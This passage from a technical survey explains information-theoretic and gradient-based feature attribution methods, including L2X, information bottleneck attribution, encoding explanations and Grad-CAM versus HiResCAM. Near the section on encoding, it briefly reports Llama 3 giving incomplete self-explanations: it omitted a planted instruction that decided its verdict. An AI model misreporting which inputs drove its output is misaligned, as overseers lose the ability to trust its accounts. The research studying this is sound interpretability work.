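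Both definitions meet Williams and Beer's three requirements: the order of the features does not matter, a single feature's redundancy is its mutual information with the outcome, and including another feature never increases redundancy. These requirements therefore do not determine a unique measure. The decomposition also becomes hard to read as features are added, with 18 parts for three features and 166 for four.

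### Axioms for explaining data

The published version of the paper on the scientist scenario, *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* by Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), replaces Shapley's axioms with a set intended for data. Its main criticism is that duplicating a feature lowers its Shapley score, as happened to $X_1$ earlier. Take three independent fair bits and an outcome that is 1 when $X_1$ is 1 and at least one of $X_2$ and $X_3$ is 1. If the value of a group of features is the information it provides about the outcome, the Shapley scores are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After three more copies of $X_1$ are added, each of the four copies scores 0.15, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ score 0.18 each. A biologist who measures many proteins connected with a suspected mechanism would lower the score of each one in the same way.

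Let $v(S)$ be the value of a group of features, such as $I(X_S;Y)$, and assume that it never falls when a feature joins. Catav and colleagues propose three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least what it adds to all the others.
- Elimination: removing features from the data never raises the score of a remaining feature.
- Minimalism: the scores are the smallest that satisfy the first two axioms.

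The uniqueness proof is short. Take any group $S$ and remove every feature except $j$ and the members of $S$. In the reduced data, the first axiom requires a score of at least $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$, and by elimination the score in the full data is at least as high. This holds for every $S$, so the score can't be lower than the largest contribution. The largest contribution itself satisfies the first two axioms, and minimalism selects it:

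$$\phi_j = \max_{S}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

When $v$ is mutual information, this score is positive exactly when a feature is strongly or weakly relevant. The running example gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because each feature adds 0.5 bits in its best context. Copying a feature leaves every score unchanged and gives the copy the same score as the original. However, the scores are no longer shares of the total. In the example they add up to 1.5 bits, although the features together provide only 0.811 bits.

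The theorem depends heavily on minimalism, because the first two axioms set only a lower limit on the scores, and any larger multiple of the scores would also satisfy them. Elimination is easier to dispute, because it assumes that measuring a new feature can show that another feature is important but never that the other feature is superfluous.

Catav and colleagues tested the method on a simulated outcome equal to $3A + 2B + C$, using 12 noisy copies of $A$, 4 of $B$ and 1 of $C$. Shapley scores ranked the copy of $C$ highest and the copies of $A$ lowest, while the new scores matched the coefficients much more closely. The Shapley ranking is expected when the credit for $A$ is divided among 12 features, so it shows a mismatch with the scientist's question rather than a computational failure.

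A second test mixed 10 genes associated with breast cancer with 40 randomly chosen ones. The new method's top three genes were all among the 10 known ones, but the same was true when each gene was scored alone, so the search for a best context added little here. The new method's rankings were more stable than those from Shapley scores. When the 40 other genes changed, the average distance between rankings of the 10 known genes was 0.03 for the new method and 0.23 for Shapley scores (0 means identical rankings).

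In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) object that the method needs an exponential number of models, undervalues correlated features that interact, and can credit features unrelated to the outcome. In the diabetes example, the method credits breakfast, which is unrelated to the outcome, because the maximum includes what breakfast adds to the glucose reading.

Janssen and colleagues' alternative first removes from the other features everything that depends on the feature being scored, then measures what that feature adds to the remainder. Subtracting the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading leaves only the effect of diabetes and noise, so breakfast adds nothing and scores 0. They report better accuracy than the earlier method on simulated and real data, with far less computation.

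They do not claim that their axioms determine a unique score, and the definition can give two answers for the same data. The remainder must be independent of the scored feature and, together with it, preserve all the information about the outcome. In the XOR example, $X_2$ qualifies as a remainder for $X_1$, and $X_1$ then adds 1 bit of information about the outcome. But the outcome itself, the XOR of the two bits, also qualifies because it is independent of $X_1$, and $X_1$ then adds 0 bits. Their proof that the method satisfies all the axioms assumes normally distributed data, for which linear regression supplies the remainder.

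### Two recent scores for dependent features

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, want correlated features to receive credit for the signal they share. They measure variance instead of bits. Their method transforms the features $X$ into independent ones, $Z$, and calculates how much of the predictable variation in $Y$ depends on each $Z_j$. It then passes that importance back to each original feature according to how strongly the feature responds to $Z_j$:

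$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}\right)\left(\frac{\partial S_l(Z)}{\partial Z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\eta(Z)$ is the expected outcome given $Z$, and $S_l(Z)$ is the expected value of $X_l$ given $Z$. For normally distributed features and a linear outcome, the scores reproduce a classical way of dividing $R^2$, the share of variance explained. If $Y = X_1$ and a second feature $X_2$ has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$, and both features have variance 1, the scores are $1 - \rho^2/2$ for $X_1$ and $\rho^2/2$ for $X_2$. When $\rho = 0.8$, they are 0.68 and 0.32.

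As $\rho$ approaches 1, these scores approach one half each. But Du and colleagues use a different transformation in their example of two exact copies, and it gives each copy the whole signal. They acknowledge that their method defines a family of scores, one for each choice of transformation. They also derive confidence intervals and apply the method to HIV-1's resistance to neutralizing antibodies, where they report stable scores. The standard intervals fail when the true importance is zero, so they are less useful for deciding whether a feature matters at all.

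Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, take the opposite approach and credit only what a feature adds to its close correlates. Their score explains a model's output $Q$ and not the true outcome. For each feature, the method selects a small group $\Phi$ of strongly dependent neighbours and calculates

$$\frac{2U}{2U + H}, \qquad U = I(Q;X_j \mid X_\Phi), \qquad H = I(Q;X_\Phi)$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when the neighbours make the feature redundant. In the running example, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are each other's neighbours, so both score 0, even though removing both would lose 0.5 of the 0.811 bits. Because the score is a ratio, it can also obscure how much information a feature provides. If the neighbours carry no information about the output, a feature that provides 0.01 bits scores 1, the same as one that provides a full bit.

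Sengupta and colleagues tested the score on simulated household electricity use by adding noisy copies of one of four true drivers. With 10 or more copies, the score changed the order of the four drivers less than plain mutual information did, but with 5 copies mutual information did not change it.

In another simulation, MCIR's top four features included 82.5% of the true drivers on average, compared with 37.5% for a Shapley division of the output's variance. The Shapley scores gave 66% of the credit to proxies, and MCIR gave them about 1%. But removing features in the order of either ranking reduced prediction accuracy about equally fast. A method can therefore be better at finding the true drivers without being better at finding the features whose removal most reduces accuracy.

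### Estimating information from a finite sample

All these definitions assume that the joint distribution is known, but the analyst usually has to estimate it. For discrete features, the simplest method replaces probabilities with observed frequencies, but its estimates quickly become unreliable as features are added. Suppose $Y$ is the XOR of the first two of 20 independent fair bits. The 19 features other than $X_1$ have 524,288 possible combinations, so in a sample of 1,000 rows nearly every row has a unique combination. Those 19 features then appear to determine the outcome, and the estimated conditional relevance of $X_1$ is close to 0, although the true value is 1 bit.

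For continuous features, one alternative estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points, but it becomes less accurate as the number of conditioning features grows. Another converts each variable to a normal distribution by rank and then uses only the correlations. This is fast, but it cannot detect pure synergy. For example, if the outcome is the product of two independent features that are symmetric around 0, all the correlations are 0 and so is the estimated information.

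MCIR reduces the problem by conditioning on only a few neighbours, but the choice of estimator still matters. On the household data, Sengupta and colleagues compared the distance-based and correlation-based estimates using the same sample and neighbours. The two top-ten lists shared only about six features on average.

Catav and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own score when $v$ measures the reduction in classification errors. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value if the number of examples is at least

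$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d + n + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d$ is the number of bits needed to specify one model from the class considered. With 50 features, 100-bit models, and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ equal to 0.05, this comes to about 124,000 examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the breast-cancer data set had only 571 patients.

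The guarantee also assumes that the analyst examines every group of features. Sampling only some groups can miss the best context and make the score too low. Taking the maximum of many noisy estimates biases the score upward, because the largest estimate is often inflated by chance.

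## Measuring the information used in a single prediction

A feature's mutual information with the outcome is an average over all inputs, so an applicant cannot use it to find out which parts of their application decided the result. Researchers have adapted the idea to single predictions by selecting a few informative features for each input, adding noise inside a network, and dividing information among features with the Shapley formula. In most of this work, $Y$ stands for the model's output rather than the true outcome.

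### Selecting the most informative features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method called L2X. It trains a second neural network, the selector, which reads an input and returns a set $S$ of $k$ features, where the user chooses $k$. The aim is to find the selection rule $\mathcal{E}$ that solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} I(X_S;Y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad S \sim \mathcal{E}(X)$$

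They show that the ideal rule picks, for each input $x$, the set of values that makes the model's output least surprising on average:

$$S^*(x) = \arg\min_S\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{p(Y \mid x_S)} \,\Big|\, x\right]$$

In the running example, the model outputs 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, and $X_3$ is a copy of $X_1$ that the model does not read. With $k = 2$, the pairs $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_2, X_3\}$ tie, because each determines the output and so provides the full 0.811 bits. The pair $\{X_1, X_3\}$ provides only 0.311 bits. The objective does not favour the pair that the model reads, so two training runs could return different pairs.

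Training the selector raises two difficulties. The probabilities $p(Y \mid x_S)$ are unknown, and there is a different distribution for every set. L2X therefore trains a third network alongside the selector. This predictor, $q$, sees the selected values in their original positions, with zeros everywhere else, and guesses the model's output. No guesser can do better on average than the true probabilities, so for any $q$

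$$I(X_S;Y) \geq H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(Y \mid X_S)\right]$$

Training both networks to raise the right-hand side tightens the bound and improves the selection. The bound applies to the predictor's entire input, including which positions the selector filled.

The other difficulty is that choosing a set is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. Trying every set is hopeless, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to pick 10 words from a 400-word review. L2X uses a smooth substitute for a random draw. The selector gives feature $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the program adds random noise $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to $\log p_i$, with $u_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, feature $i$ has the largest total with probability exactly $p_i$. L2X then replaces "take the largest" with

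$$C_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\right)}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$ (Chen, Song and colleagues used 0.1), one feature's value in each draw is usually close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The program repeats the draw $k$ times and multiplies each input feature by the largest value drawn for it. If two draws select the same feature, the selection has fewer than $k$ features. After training, the selector explains a new input in one run by ranking the features and keeping the top $k$, while LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of runs of the original model.

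Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. When they blanked out all but ten selected words, the network gave its original answer for 90.8% of reviews. Human raters who saw only the ten words agreed with the network 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% reported for raters who read whole reviews. That comparison excludes reviews that raters judged neutral from the ten words, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches were enough to reproduce 95.8% of the network's answers.

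The blanking test can also break the tie in the running example because, unlike the objective, it depends on which inputs the model uses. If the original model receives only $X_2$ and $X_3$, with $X_1$ set to 0, it always outputs 0 and gets (1,1,1) wrong.

### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measure information inside the network under study. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, takes the activations $R$ of one layer and mixes each with random noise $\varepsilon$:

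$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

The noise has the same mean and variance as the neuron's activations over the data set. When $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and when $\lambda = 0$ the later layers receive only noise. For each image, the method adjusts one $\lambda$ per activation to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the target class a high probability. The second is the information that passes through the noise, which a larger $\beta$ penalizes more heavily. The network's weights stay fixed, so the optimization adds noise to activations where the network can still predict the target class without them.

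Measuring $\mathcal{L}_I$ requires the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$. It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from $p$ with a code designed for $q$, and it is never negative. The mutual information of $R$ and $Z$ is the average divergence of $P(Z \mid R)$ from $P(Z)$. But $P(Z)$ mixes the results for every possible image, and nobody can compute it. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution $Q$, which treats the neurons as independent and normally distributed. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ inside the logarithm gives

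$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\left[D(P(Z \mid R) \,\|\, Q)\right] - D(P(Z) \,\|\, Q)$$

The subtracted term cannot be negative, so the first term is an upper bound on the information. That first term is $\mathcal{L}_I$. It is easy to compute, because it compares two normal distributions. For an activation that lies $t$ standard deviations from the neuron's mean, it works out as

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 t^2 - 1}{2\ln 2} - \log_2(1-\lambda) \ \text{ bits}$$

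An equal mix of signal and noise therefore counts as 0.64 bits if the activation is one standard deviation away from its mean, and 2.08 bits if it is three away. Adding up the bits at each location and enlarging the result to the size of the image produces a heat map.

The bound holds for the average over images, but a heat map shows the term for one image, which can be lower than the exact value for that image. The number of bits also depends on $\beta$ and the layer. In tests with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a high enough $\beta$ removed all the information and left a blank map.

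A score of zero means that the network still predicted the class after noise replaced the activations of that region and all other zero-scoring regions at once. Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use these regions when no noise is present. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, the method may keep one dog and discard the other, although the network normally responds to both. The researchers also found that the network usually gave the target class a probability close to one with the noise added, which suggests that the noise had removed evidence against that class. A region that lowers the network's confidence in the class can thus score zero. The noise enters at a hidden layer, where each location summarizes a patch of the image, so the guarantee covers those summaries and not individual pixels.

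In 2020 the method outperformed ten others in five of six comparisons on ResNet-50 and an older classifier, VGG-16. Four comparisons measured how the output changed as tiles of the image were removed in order of their scores, and the method lost one of these, 0.573 to 0.577. The other two measured the share of the highest-scored pixels that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. That share was 62% for ResNet-50 and 59% for VGG-16, against 47% and 44% for the best competitors.

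Schulz and colleagues tuned their method's settings on the tile-removal measure but ran the competing methods with the settings suggested in the original papers, which gave the new method an advantage in those four comparisons. The box test has other weaknesses. A box can include irrelevant areas, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. A network might also rely on something outside the box, such as the tracks under a locomotive, and an accurate heat map would then score badly.

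Later work applied the method to other kinds of models and changed where the noise goes. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) moved the bottleneck to the input, which gives finer maps. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapted the method to models that match pictures with captions. This version needs no class labels, because it keeps whatever in the picture helps predict the caption's features and whatever in the caption helps predict the picture's features. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trained an image model with built-in bottlenecks that limit how much information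 one part of the picture can pass to another.

### Dividing bits with the Shapley formula

The Shapley formula can divide any value function among the features, including one measured in bits. If the value of a group of features is its mutual information with the output, $v(S) = I(X_S;Y)$, the scores in the running example are (0.187, 0.437, 0.187). They add up to 0.811 bits, the mutual information between all the features together and the output, so they satisfy completeness, unlike scores that measure each feature's mutual information separately.

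For a single input there are several candidates for $v$. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, compare them. One measures how far the prediction from partial knowledge is from the full prediction:

$$v_{KL}(S) = -D\left(p(Y \mid x) \,\|\, p(Y \mid x_S)\right)$$

At the input (1,1,1) the output is certainly 1, so $v_{KL}(S)$ is $\log_2$ of the probability of a 1 given the known features. That probability is 1/4 with no features known and 1/2 with any one known, so the first feature revealed adds 1 bit. $X_2$ adds 1 bit in every order. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are copies of each other, so each adds 1 bit only if it is revealed before the other, which happens in half of the orders. The scores are therefore (0.5, 1, 0.5). They sum to 2 bits, the surprisal of an output with probability 1/4.

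These local scores average to the global ones over the four inputs, though some are negative. At (1,0,1) the output is 0, and $X_1$ has a score of −0.195 because seeing that $X_1 = 1$ makes an output of 0 less likely.

Watson and colleagues mainly want to explain a model's uncertainty. In their example, $Y$ is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Ordinary Shapley scores attribute the predicted value entirely to $X$, although $Z$ determines how much to trust it. They therefore propose $v(S) = -H(Y \mid x_S)$, so that a feature gets credit for reducing uncertainty. In the running example, this gives (0.104, 0.604, 0.104). $X_1$ scores lower than before because learning only that $X_1 = 1$ raises the uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit.

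They also prove that, for both of these value functions, a feature contributes zero to a group $S$ at every input if and only if it is independent of the outcome given the features in $S$. For the usual value function, the expected prediction, independence implies a contribution of zero, but the converse fails because $Z$ contributes zero without being independent of $Y$.

Both functions need the probabilities $p(Y \mid x_S)$ for every group of features. An alternative that takes less computation is to resample the absent features and average the uncertainty of the full model's predictions. The resulting scores explain why the model is more or less certain about this input than about a typical one. The model in the running example is never uncertain, so this method gives every feature a score of 0.

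*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin et al., 2026) extends this less computationally demanding version to models with several outputs, such as hourly weather forecasts. It scores features at three levels: for each output separately, for each output given the earlier ones, and for all the outputs jointly. Suppose a model predicts two fair coin flips, and the second flip copies the first if a feature $X$ is 1 but is independent of it if $X$ is 0. Both values of $X$ are equally likely. Each flip has 1 bit of entropy either way, so $X$ scores 0 at the first level. Jointly, the flips have 1 bit if $X = 1$ and 2 bits if $X = 0$, an average of 1.5, so $X = 1$ scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 bits. At the middle level, $X = 1$ scores 0 for the first flip and −0.5 bits for the second. Koenen and colleagues prove that a feature's middle-level scores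 always add up to its joint score, because joint entropy is the sum of each output's entropy given the earlier ones.

Covert and colleagues show that many ordinary removal-based scores also measure information if the method fills in absent features from their conditional distribution and the model outputs the true probabilities. A value function based on average logarithmic loss then equals the mutual information between the known features and the true outcome, up to a constant. One based on the loss for a single known answer equals that answer's pointwise mutual information, which is how much less surprising the known features make it. Measuring information about the model's own output requires only the condition on absent features.

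The running example shows why the first condition matters. If we draw the absent features from their marginal distribution, the logarithm of the average prediction gives scores of (1, 1, 0) bits. These scores add up to 2 bits, but they no longer measure the information in the features, because marginal draws ignore what $X_3$ implies about $X_1$.

| Quantity divided, at (1,1,1) unless stated | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
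|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the predicted value (conditional) | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| Mutual information, averaged over inputs | 0.187 | 0.437 | 0.187 | 0.811 bits |
| Divergence from the full prediction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| Fall in entropy | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.104 | 0.811 bits |
| Logarithm of the prediction (marginal) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

Every row follows from the same formula and axioms. The axioms determine how to divide a total among the features, and that total depends on both the information measure and the way absent features are filled in.

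### Selections that give away the answer

The main objection to learned selectors such as L2X is that they can encode the prediction in their choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* by training L2X on images of handwritten digits and letting it select only one of the 784 pixels. The predictor still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. One pixel's brightness cannot carry that much information. The selector had identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in the choice of pixel, and the predictor, trained jointly with the selector, had learned to decode that choice.

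The same thing can happen in the running example with $k = 1$:

| Input | Output | Feature shown |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | $X_1 = 0$ |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | $X_1 = 0$ |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | $X_2 = 0$ |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | $X_3 = 1$ |

A predictor that outputs 1 whenever it receives $X_3$ is always correct, so the selection carries the full 0.811 bits, although no single feature carries more than 0.311. A person who reads the explanation for (1,1,1) learns that $X_3 = 1$. Given that fact alone, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model does not use $X_3$.

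Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favors this outcome under common conditions. The best solution never selects more than one feature if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and larger selections incur a larger penalty.

They prove a similar result for features that only decide which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for instance, an abnormal level of the protein troponin suggests that a heart scan will best predict survival, while a normal level suggests that a chest X-ray will. A selector can read the troponin level, show the appropriate image and leave troponin out, because the choice of image already reveals whether the level is normal. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis of such "switch" features to numerical outcomes and to any number of classes.

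Jethani and colleagues address this by training the predictor separately, on randomly chosen features. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible whatever the input, so the choice of features reveals nothing about the input and the predictor has to learn the true $p(Y \mid x_S)$. They call this predictor EVAL-X when they use it to check explanations, and REAL-X when they use it to train a new selector. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing, while REAL-X's fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

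That comparison favours REAL-X because REAL-X trains on essentially the same measure. In a more independent check, two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, the next method 2.29 and L2X 3.57. The ranking shows that REAL-X's selections are useful to a doctor, but it cannot show which parts of the image the selector itself relied on.

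A milder form of the problem affects scores computed for one chosen class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a hospital note that implies a 55% chance of readmission and states that the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation for the class "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score, and a reader who sees only the highlighted words might put the chance at 80%. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all have this weakness. Jethani et al. suggest SHAP-KL instead, which computes Shapley values from the divergence $v_{KL}$ above, so features get credit for bringing the whole set of class probabilities closer to the full prediction.

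### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the objection into a definition. Let $E_v$ be 1 when the selector picks the set $v$, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur, $Y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the selected values are known:

$$Y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

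In the table above, $X_3 = 1$ is compatible with both outputs, but the selector shows it only when the output is 1. The selector's choice therefore provides one bit of information about the output beyond what the value provides. If an explanation is not encoding, a reader can ignore how the selector chose the features and reason from their values alone.

The definition also reveals a gap in the earlier remedy. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding, but their proof requires that the selector can choose any number of features. If that number is limited, an encoding explanation can score higher than a non-encoding one. EVAL-X averages the log probability of the correct output given the selected values, so the best possible score in the running example is 0. The encoding selector scores −0.25 bits, because it loses 1 bit on one input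 in four. A selector that always shows $X_2$ is non-encoding and scores −0.5 bits.

In this example, every one-feature selector with the highest score encodes. To get that score, it must show a 0 whenever the input contains one. It therefore shows a 1 only for (1,1,1), and that 1 reveals the output whichever feature it picks.

REAL-X has this problem in practice. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a simulation with a switch feature, at least 80% of its selections matched an encoding rule that hides the switch. They also built images in which a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. REAL-X, when limited to one patch, always selected the relevant animal instead of the colour.

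Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice itself:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v;Y \mid x_v = a)\right]$$

In the running example, the penalized information averages 0.25 bits, so the encoding selector scores $-0.25 - 0.25\alpha$ and falls below the non-encoding one when $\alpha$ exceeds 1. Puli and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$. A non-encoding explanation cannot score below $-H(Y)$, which is −0.811 here, so any lower score shows that the explanation is encoding.

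The converse does not hold. The theorem guarantees that a large enough $\alpha$ exists for any given pair of explanations, but the required value depends on the pair, so an explanation that encodes only slightly can pass at a fixed $\alpha$. Estimating the penalty also requires training additional models, and errors in those models can penalize explanations that do not encode.

The test works on explanations from any source, including language models. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews that used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and to list every word it used to reach its verdict. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that really described the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which one it was. Its explanations scored −2.78, well below the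 threshold of −0.69 for that data set.

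## Activation maps and relevance passed back through a network

A convolutional network, a standard design for image models, applies the same small set of neurons at every location of a picture. The activations of one neuron across all locations form a grid called a feature map. A late layer may have hundreds of these grids, each perhaps 7 × 7 or 14 × 14. The grids keep the picture's layout, so researchers can combine them into a heat map showing where the evidence for a class lies.

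### Splitting a class score over the picture

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that for one common design the heat map accounts for the class score exactly. The network averages each feature map over its locations, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of the averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of map $k$ at location $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of locations, $w^c_k$ for the weight of map $k$ in class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

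$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left[\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right]$$

The bracket is the class activation map (CAM) at location $(i,j)$. Its average over all locations is the class score minus the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it barely affected accuracy. CAM therefore satisfies completeness, with all-zero feature maps as the baseline.

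The split is exact only on the coarse grid. Each location in a late layer responds to a wide patch of the picture, and stretching the map to full size cannot show which pixels in the patch mattered. The maps are still good at finding objects. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each map and got a localization error of 37.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their network was trained without boxes, and an older network trained with them had an error of 34.2%.

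### What averaging the gradients loses

To use CAM, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of existing networks and train them again, which usually cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by replacing the weights with averaged gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

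In a network built for CAM, the gradient for map $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$ at every location, so averaging over locations doesn't change it. Apart from the ReLU, Grad-CAM and CAM then agree up to a constant factor. In other networks the gradient varies by location, and averaging discards that variation.

Suppose a network has one feature map with two locations. Their activations are 4 and 2, and the final layer gives them weights of 3 and −1, so the score is 12 − 2 = 10. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM assigns 4 and 2 to the locations. These values add up to 6 rather than 10, and the second location gets a positive value although it lowered the score.

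Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own gradient before adding anything up:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 12 and −2. If a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the class score is a weighted sum of their activations plus a bias, and the gradients are that layer's weights. The HiResCAM values then add up to the score minus the bias. The proof does not hold for networks with two or more such layers, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for them.

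Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the raw values, not the map a user sees. Both methods set negative values to zero with a ReLU for display and rescale the rest. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they are interested in evidence for a class, and they report that maps without it localized objects less well. Fanale (2026) points out in *GRALIS* that the ReLU destroys linearity. If a location's raw value is 3 under one model and −2 under another, the ReLU gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but the sum of the two models gives 1.

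Draelos and Carin measured how far each method's maps lay from the true contributions of the locations, on two networks and 20 classes. The distance was always 0 for HiResCAM, as the theorem implies, and ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM. They also ran a more informative survey, in which online workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each one. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

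So the less exact map often looks better. But on a chest scan, Grad-CAM made it seem that a model had based a lung finding on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Draelos and Carin conclude that tests of overlap with the object, such as the box test described earlier, cannot measure whether an explanation is correct. This weakens one part of the original case for Grad-CAM, its lower localization error than plain gradients (56.5% against 61.1%).

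### Relevance as a conserved quantity

Activation maps stop at a late layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as the total relevance and require every layer to preserve that total. Each neuron $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

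$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. The relevance of a lower neuron is the sum of the relevance it receives.

In an example network, two lower neurons have activations 1 and 2. Neuron A weights them by 1 and 1, so its total is 1 + 2 = 3. Neuron B weights them by 3 and −1, so its total is 3 − 2 = 1. The output is 2A + 2B = 8, of which A supplies 6 and B supplies 2.

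| | From A | From B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower neuron 1 | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 2 × 3/1 = 6 | 8 |
| Lower neuron 2 | 6 × 2/3 = 4 | 2 × (−2)/1 = −4 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Lower neuron 2's score of zero makes sense because the neuron raises A and lowers B by the same amount. But other scores satisfy conservation too. A popular variant passes relevance back only along positive contributions. All of B's relevance of 2 then goes to lower neuron 1, and the scores become 4 and 4, which also add up to 8. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results.

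In practice, users also relax the constraint. The shares become very large when a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, so one common rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the magnitude of the denominator. A study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used $\varepsilon = 1$ in the classification layer. In the example, this would give shares of 4.5 and 1, so 2.5 of the original 8 would be lost.

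LRP's scores also depend on whether the bias receives a share of the relevance. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is. This holds if the bias is treated as another input and receives a share. In the running example, ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$) at (1,1,1), the bias then receives −1 and the features score (1, 1, 0). If the bias receives no share, the features score (0.5, 0.5, 0).

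### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) avoids the question of the bias by passing back changes in activation instead of activations. It runs the network on both the input and a reference input, and records how much each neuron differs between the two runs. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels.

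Where a neuron sums its inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times its change. Where the neuron applies its curve $\sigma$, the Rescale rule uses a multiplier, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) writes as the ratio

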